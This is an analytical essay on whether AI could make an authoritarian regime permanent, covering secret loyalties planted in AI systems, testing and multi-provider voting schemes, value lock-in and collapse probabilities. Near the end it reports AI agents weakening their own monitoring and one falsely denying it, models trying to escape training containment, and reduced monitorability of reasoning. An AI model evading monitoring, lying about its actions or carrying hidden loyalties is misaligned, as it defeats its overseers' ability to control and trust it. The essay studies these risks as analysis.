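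Replacing human guards with copies of one AI system makes a ruler much safer from a lone assassin but more exposed to a complete betrayal. Suppose a ruler has 100 human guards, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being a traitor. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one is a traitor, but almost no chance that most of them are. If the guards are instead 100 copies of an AI system with a 1 percent chance of a secret loyalty, there is a 99 percent chance that none is a traitor and a 1 percent chance that all are. The difference would be smaller in practice, because human guards share grievances and commanders and so are not really independent.

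A secret loyalty could also outlast the person who introduced it. Davidson and colleagues describe a chief executive who orders an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the executive. Those systems then design their successors, and no human employee would have to know about the loyalty. Dismissing the executive would leave it in place, whereas a general's hold on the army usually weakens after dismissal.

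Banerjee argues that defenders have structural advantages, although they still have work to do. For instance, they can run a model through thousands of staged situations, which nobody could do with a general. This works well against common misbehaviour, but if a secret loyalty affects the system's behaviour in only one situation in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. Someone who plants a loyalty can also choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try, whereas KataGo's attackers had to search for positions that the program misjudged. Preventing secret changes may therefore be easier than finding them later. Banerjee recommends preventing unauthorized or secret edits to a model's weights, training data or training equipment.

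### Dividing the engineers and checking the machines

A ruler who can't judge an engineer's work can still compare its results with those of another team. Two separate teams could build surveillance systems that watch the same city, and if only one system reported troops on the road, the ruler would know something was wrong without reading any code. Rulers have long had rival security agencies watch one another, and some of the same problems would return. The teams would share less, and each might spend its time discrediting the other. Some of this duplication is easier with software, because both systems can receive the same camera footage, while rival agencies have to recruit their own informants.

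The ruler could also stage fake plots to see whether the system reports them. If engineers were hiding one alert in ten at random, 20 fake plots would have an 88 percent chance of exposing them. Such tests would catch laziness and routine corruption, but would probably miss engineers who hide nothing until one particular general begins a coup.

To guard against secret loyalties, Davidson and colleagues recommend audits and, for critical systems, buying AI from several independent providers. How much using several providers helps depends on how their systems share control. Suppose each system independently has a 1 percent chance of having a secret loyalty, and a disloyal system might order the guards to attack the ruler or block an order to defend him.

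| Arrangement | Chance that disloyal systems can order an attack | Chance that they can block a defence |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 100 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 |
| Two systems, either can give orders | 199 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two systems, both must agree | 1 in 10,000 | 199 in 10,000 |
| Three systems, majority decides | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

With two systems, the ruler can reduce one threat only by increasing the other. Paying for a third reduces both risks by about 97 percent. The X-29 had three digital channels for the same reason, so that two could outvote a faulty one. However, few companies build advanced AI, and three systems trained on the same tampered data could fail together. Whoever controls the device that counts the votes could also overrule all three, so that device would have to be simple enough for the ruler's own people to inspect.

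These remedies create a particular problem for a dictator. Davidson and colleagues also want rules against misuse, and they want developers to share advanced systems with several parties so that no single person can use them to take power. An independent auditor who can find a system's secret loyalty to a rival would also discover what the dictator had ordered the system to do. A dictator who keeps auditors out for this reason has fewer ways to detect a betrayal.

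Even with good checks, automation would reduce some dependencies much more than others. A government that automates censorship or the sorting of intelligence reports needs fewer people and can watch each of them more easily. It depends as much as before on the police and soldiers who make arrests, until machines can do that too. It relies on far fewer engineers than it did officials, but each engineer could do more damage and leave less trace. The government can see from the contract that a foreign supplier could withdraw its service, but the supplier's influence over how a model behaves is harder to see.

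The ruler might therefore try to automate the engineering as well. Gunitsky expects AI systems to need human engineers for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon be fully autonomous. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi share Gunitsky's doubts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. Removing engineers would leave fewer people who could sabotage the system. But engineers are also the most likely to notice that someone else has tampered with it, so a ruler who dismissed them all would have to rely on other machines to find a secret loyalty.

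## A regime defended entirely by advanced AI

A ruler who replaced the engineers as well as the officials and guards would depend on machines for every part of the regime's defence. No such regime exists, and perhaps nobody will ever be able to build one. In this hypothetical case, AI detects dissent, AI-controlled weapons and robots replace soldiers and police, AI maintains the other AI systems, and no outside power can invade. The ruler and the population are still human.

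How robust the regime has to be depends on what the ruler wants to preserve. A ruler who wants to stay in power for life needs the regime to last perhaps fifty years, but one who wants a religion or a dynasty to govern forever needs AI that will keep pursuing that goal long after everyone who chose it has died. The best-known argument that AI could make a regime permanent is about the second goal.

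### Why it might last

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. The goals of human institutions change because members die and their replacements want different things or interpret the founders' wishes differently. An AI system need not age, and its owner can copy it exactly.

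Digital storage can also preserve the goals themselves. Suppose each stored copy of a bit, a 0 or 1, has a one-in-1,000 chance of flipping before the next check, and each check resets all the copies to the value most of them hold. The chance of ending up with the wrong value is about three in a million with three copies and about one in 29 billion with seven. The chance never reaches zero, but each extra pair of copies cuts it nearly 300-fold, so a regime could protect its founding instructions for a very long time without much storage.

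Preserving the words of an instruction does not preserve its meaning, as disputes over old constitutions show. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a whole mind, so that the regime can start an unaltered copy and ask it about cases the founder never considered. The same method would help against drift. If experience had changed a working system's aims, other copies could compare its decisions with those of a freshly started original and replace it.

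Keeping copies on several continents would also protect against losing one to a fire or an earthquake. The regime need never face a succession crisis, because its machines would follow a stored set of goals rather than a person. In Syria, Hafez al-Assad's illness in 1983 set elite troops loyal to him against those loyal to his brother.

The argument shows that a permanent regime is feasible, not that it is likely. Its clearest case is an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers set up together, which would be in a much stronger position than a single dictator. The argument also requires AI that reliably adopts the goals its makers intend, and many researchers doubt that anyone knows how to build this. But AI that adopted the wrong goals by accident could still make a regime permanent by using the same copies and checks to preserve those goals. The ruler could then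 lose control without the subjects being freed.

### Later versions and objections

The philosopher William MacAskill restated the case in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), in reply to the common objection that the effects of anything people do now will eventually "wash out", as those of most ancient decisions seem to have done. A summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, lists developments that could make effects last, including institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings. An immortal ruler would remove the problem of succession. MacAskill is "not very confident" that these will happen but thinks them likely enough to be worth preparing for.

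In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objected to an earlier version of the argument. He wrote that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is not at issue. That limit would matter to someone adding up value over the whole future of the universe, but for people living under the regime, a billion years would be effectively permanent.

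*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes a more practical criticism. It accepts that governing systems could preserve the values specified for them at the start, but argues that people's values would keep changing. By 2050, systems built on the values of 2026 could be working against what people want. That would be a serious failure for a democracy, but a dictator who never meant to follow public opinion would lose nothing unless discontent could still bring down the regime, and this regime's machines exist to prevent that.

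### Twice the budget

The model of a town that divides its spending between floods and earthquakes can be put to use again here. Let a revolt take the place of the flood and a coup take the place of the earthquake, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If AI doubles what the ruler can do, the best plan's spending rises from 0.75 and 0.25 to 1.5 and 0.5. Should the forecast have the probabilities the wrong way round, the expected loss is

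0.1/1.5 + 0.9/0.5 = 1.87.

Splitting the original budget equally would have given a loss of 2, so the tuned defence with twice the resources does better even when its forecast is completely wrong. The last column of the table shows the loss if an opponent sees the plan and chooses the threat.

| Budget | Plan | Forecast right | Forecast swapped | Opponent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal split | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
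| 1 | Tuned | 1.60 | 3.73 | 4.00 |
| 2 | Equal split | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Tuned | 0.80 | 1.87 | 2.00 |

The tradeoff therefore applies only when resources are fixed. A ruler with a budget of 2 still has to choose between the last two rows, and the tuned plan is still the more fragile one. But a ruler who replaces an equal split of the old budget with a tuned plan using the new one is safer if the forecast is right, slightly safer if it is wrong, and no worse off against a clever opponent. Better protection against revolts has to make the regime more vulnerable to coups only if its budget is fixed, and AI might well enlarge that budget.

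The ruler's opponents might have AI too. If their AI made every attack twice as damaging, that would cancel the benefit of the larger budget. A regime could prevent this by controlling all the powerful computers, and it would have a good chance of doing so if no outside power could threaten it.

A threat that the ruler never listed gets no resources. Since the loss in this model is 1 divided by the spending, the loss from that threat is unbounded however large the total budget is, because a larger budget only increases spending on the listed threats. A real ruler can't lose more than everything, so in practice "unbounded" means the end of the regime.

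If the ruler learns of a third threat that has a probability of 0.001, the square-root rule assigns it 2.4 percent of the budget. With a budget of 2, this limits the damage from the new threat to about 20, which is still very large, and raises the total expected loss only from 0.80 to 0.84. The regime's safety therefore depends more on knowing which threats to defend against than on the size of its budget.

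### Keeping something in reserve

A ruler can also prepare for unlisted threats by holding back resources that would work against anything. Suppose the ruler with a budget of 2 keeps 0.2 in reserve and divides the rest as before, 1.35 against revolts and 0.45 against coups. When a threat appears, the reserve joins whatever the ruler has already assigned to it. An unlisted threat now costs 1/0.2 = 5, rather than everything. The expected loss from the two listed threats is

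0.9/1.55 + 0.1/0.65 = 0.73,

which is lower than the 0.80 of the plan without a reserve. Flexible resources are better even against expected threats, because only one threat occurs at a time in this model and the reserve can always go where it is needed.

Unlike any defence in the earlier cases, general AI could move quickly between very different tasks. A firebreak can't move, and a regiment trained to guard a palace can't run a power station next week. The AI in a data centre could switch from reading messages to designing a vaccine within minutes. If most of the regime's defences were this flexible, it would no longer be exposed to rare threats just because the ruler had thought them unlikely.

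But a reserve helps only if it arrives in time and the threats don't all come at once. A drought that caused a food shortage, a revolt and a power failure would force the ruler to divide the reserve among them. The reserve is also more dangerous than the specialized defences it replaces, because a system that can take over any task in an emergency could also seize the capital, which software that only recognizes faces could not do.

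### Can AI find the threats its designers missed?

General AI is already good at finding some hidden weaknesses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concludes that the company's model Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI uses this kind of ability to test its own defences. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says that the company's strongest models continually try to break out of the containment in which it trains them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports that the company admits it still can't guarantee that the barriers would hold against more capable models.

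Software flaws are relatively easy for an AI to find because each attempt to break in clearly succeeds or fails, and the model can try thousands of times. The ruler can't stage a thousand revolutions to see which succeed. AI could simulate them, but the simulated people would behave as the AI expects, so a mistake in its expectations would affect both the simulation and the defence.

There are also too many combinations of conditions to check. If 1,000 conditions might matter, such as a bad harvest or a banking scandal, there are about 166 million sets of three. Finding the attacks took most of the computation even in the Go experiments, and Go is far simpler than a country.

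A defence can work without a complete list of the possible causes of failure. A backup generator works whether the main supply failed because of a flood, a saboteur or a solar storm. The ruler can list the few things the regime needs to survive, such as electricity, communications and control of the weapons, and have the AI prepare for the loss of each. Many unlisted threats can bring down the regime only by damaging something on this list, so the regime may survive them without having predicted them. The remaining danger comes from threats that leave all of these working but controlled by the wrong people or used for the wrong goal.

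The list might also go out of date. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A regime with no rivals could avoid this by refusing to upgrade, and could then spend centuries testing one system. But it would lose the ability to adapt, and anyone who obtained a copy of the system could search it for weaknesses, as the attackers did with frozen copies of KataGo, and would have just as long to do so.

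### One flaw in every copy

Error correction preserves the original system, including its mistakes. If that system misinterprets one kind of order, all of its copies will too, and error correction will reverse any change that leads a copy to interpret the order correctly. The same kind of common-mode failure grounded airlines in 2024, but the company behind the Falcon software could recognize the crash as a fault. In a regime defended entirely by AI, the systems that look for faults may have the same fault and fail to recognize it.

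The usual remedy for a shared flaw is to run several different systems. This conflicts with part of the argument for permanence, which is that identical copies have nothing to fight over because they agree about what the founder wanted. Systems built by different methods might interpret the same instructions differently. If each controlled part of the army, the ruler would again have to worry about rival forces, and the systems could end up fighting a civil war.

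The regime could reduce both dangers, with some drawbacks, by having different AI systems vote on each decision without giving each system its own weapons. The systems would still share the same stored goals, so if the founder had ordered the regime to keep wheat production above a certain level forever, they might all agree on measures that ruined the soil.

### AI that stops serving the ruler

A regime defended entirely by armed AI would create a new threat, because the AI could turn on the ruler and there would be no human troops to stop it. Engineers might have secretly made the system loyal to someone else before the ruler dismissed them, but it could also act against the ruler without anyone having planned it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own behaviour, and that one then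 falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

Either explanation would alarm a ruler, because a guard who leaves the gate open after misunderstanding an order lets in the same enemies as one who took a bribe. But the agents were doing ordinary programming, and neither case shows that AI would try to seize power.

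Newer models also behave better in some tests. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor. A ruler who hoped to verify the guards' loyalty by reading their reasoning would have to consider both results, because fewer flags are reassuring only if the monitor would still detect as much misbehaviour.

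Even a perfectly faithful AI might come into conflict with the regime's founder. Suppose the founder orders it to protect the official religion against everyone, then loses faith twenty years later. If the founder can cancel the order, so can a thief with the founder's credentials, or a courtier who has learned to manipulate the founder, now old and confused. If nobody can cancel it, the AI will treat the founder as a dissident. Making a regime's goals harder to change protects them from usurpers, but it also takes power away from the person who chose them.

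A ruler who cares only about staying in power could ask the AI for obedience and accept that the regime may not outlive them. Such a regime would lack most of the permanence that Finnveden and colleagues describe, but it is probably what most dictators would want.

### What the ruler no longer hears

Replacing officials with AI would remove one familiar source of false information, the provincial governor who hides a bad harvest to protect a career. But the denial by OpenAI's agent shows that a machine can still give a false report for other reasons, and in this regime the ruler would have nobody to ask for a second account. A general who doubted the official figures could once telephone a friend in the provinces. If every camera feed, message and statistic reached the palace through one AI system, the ruler would know only what that system passed on.

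The population would also go on hiding its opinions, probably more carefully than before. Hidden opposition used to be dangerous for rulers because a sudden revolt could win over the soldiers. Machines would not go home as the garrisons in Aleppo and Hama did, so the regime could be badly mistaken about public opinion and still survive. It might not even need the public's work or taxes if AI also ran the economy. The regime's ignorance would then mostly harm its subjects, since a government that can't be overthrown has little reason to find out that people are hungry.

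The ruler could keep a few human inspectors, or allow people to complain without punishment, as China does with some petitions. Inspectors would bring back a little of the dependence on people that the ruler had tried to end. But a dozen inspectors without weapons or access to the system would pose little risk, and they could at least report when the AI wrongly described a city as calm.

### Changes too slow for an alarm

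Such a regime would design its alarms mostly to detect sudden events, because coups and revolts are sudden. An alarm set to sound when the capital's groundwater falls by more than 2 percent in a year would never sound if the level fell by 1 percent every year, even though half the water would be gone after 69 years.

A better alarm would compare each year with the first. If it were set to sound at a total loss of 10 percent, it would sound in the eleventh year. The regime can therefore easily catch slow changes in anything it measures and compares with a fixed starting point, and AI could monitor millions of such quantities continuously. It would still miss changes in things that nobody had thought to measure.

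*Policy myopia* describes how a government could lose its ability to plan far ahead within decades, as urgent events constantly interrupt long-term work and economists who can forecast slow dangers leave for other jobs. AI systems would not resign, and a regime with spare computing power could permanently assign some of it to long-term problems. Whether it did so would depend on its original goals, and a founder who mainly feared assassins might not have included protection against slow dangers such as groundwater depletion.

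The regime's own technology could also produce slow dangers. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the lineages that have survived longest on Earth lack general intelligence, and that general intelligence creates threats to the survival of any species that has it. The evidence is thin, because very few species have had general intelligence, and the old lineages may have survived for other reasons, such as their enormous populations. But the warning applies to a regime whose machines keep inventing things, because each invention might bring a danger the regime had not anticipated along with new resources.

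### How long would it survive?

Even very small risks add up over centuries. If a regime has the same chance h of collapsing every year, whatever happened in earlier years, the chance that it lasts t years is

(1 − h)ᵗ.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
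| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A yearly collapse risk of 1 percent would be excellent for most dictators, who need only a few decades, but a regime with that risk has almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million. Nobody could confirm a risk that low from experience. Even a thousand years without a collapse would not rule out a yearly risk of 0.3 percent, because a regime with that risk has a 5 percent chance of lasting that long by luck.

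A regime that faces the same risk of collapse every year will eventually fall, because its chance of surviving is multiplied by the same number below 1 each year and shrinks towards zero. If the risk falls fast enough, however, the regime may never collapse. Suppose the risk starts at 1 percent a year and halves every fifty years, as the AI finds and repairs the regime's weaknesses. The yearly risks then add up to a finite total, and the regime has about a 48 percent chance of never collapsing. A slower decline may not be enough. If the risk is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on, the regime has a 9 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and will eventually fall.

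Risk could also rise, for example because some slow change goes unnoticed. A constant yearly risk of 0.01 percent would give a regime an even chance of lasting nearly 7,000 years. If that risk instead grew by 1 percent of its own value each year, the regime would have an even chance of lasting only about 430 years.

The calculation also goes wrong if the risks in different years have a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that the founding software has a serious hidden flaw. The regime's chance of collapsing each year is 2 percent with the flaw and 0.001 percent without it. The average is about 1 percent, which in the table leaves almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. The true chance is about 50 percent, because the regime will almost certainly last that long if the flaw is absent and almost certainly won't if it is present. A century without a collapse would lower the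 chance that the flaw is there from 50 to about 12 percent.

This last calculation describes the hypothetical regime better than the table does, because identical copies of one system would all be sound or all share the same flaw, year after year. The arithmetic therefore can't settle whether the regime would be permanent. Permanence is a serious possibility if AI keeps finding and repairing weaknesses, since the yearly risk should then fall. But if slow changes or new inventions keep adding dangers, we should expect the regime to end, though perhaps only after many lifetimes.

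### What might follow a collapse

All these figures measure how long one regime lasts, but its subjects could remain unfree for longer. If the AI stopped serving the ruler, it might go on ruling by itself. A rival who stole the ruler's credentials would control the same cameras and weapons, which would work as well as before. Suppose such a regime has a 1 percent chance of falling each year, and nine times out of ten another of the same kind replaces it. People would then wait a thousand years, on average, for a collapse that led to something else.

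A failure that destroyed the machines would at least leave none for a successor to seize. But if the machines also grew the food and ran the water supply, many people might die. The survivors would have to form a government without parties, unions or courts of their own, because the regime would always have prevented people from organizing. An armed group that had saved a few working weapons could take power long before they did.
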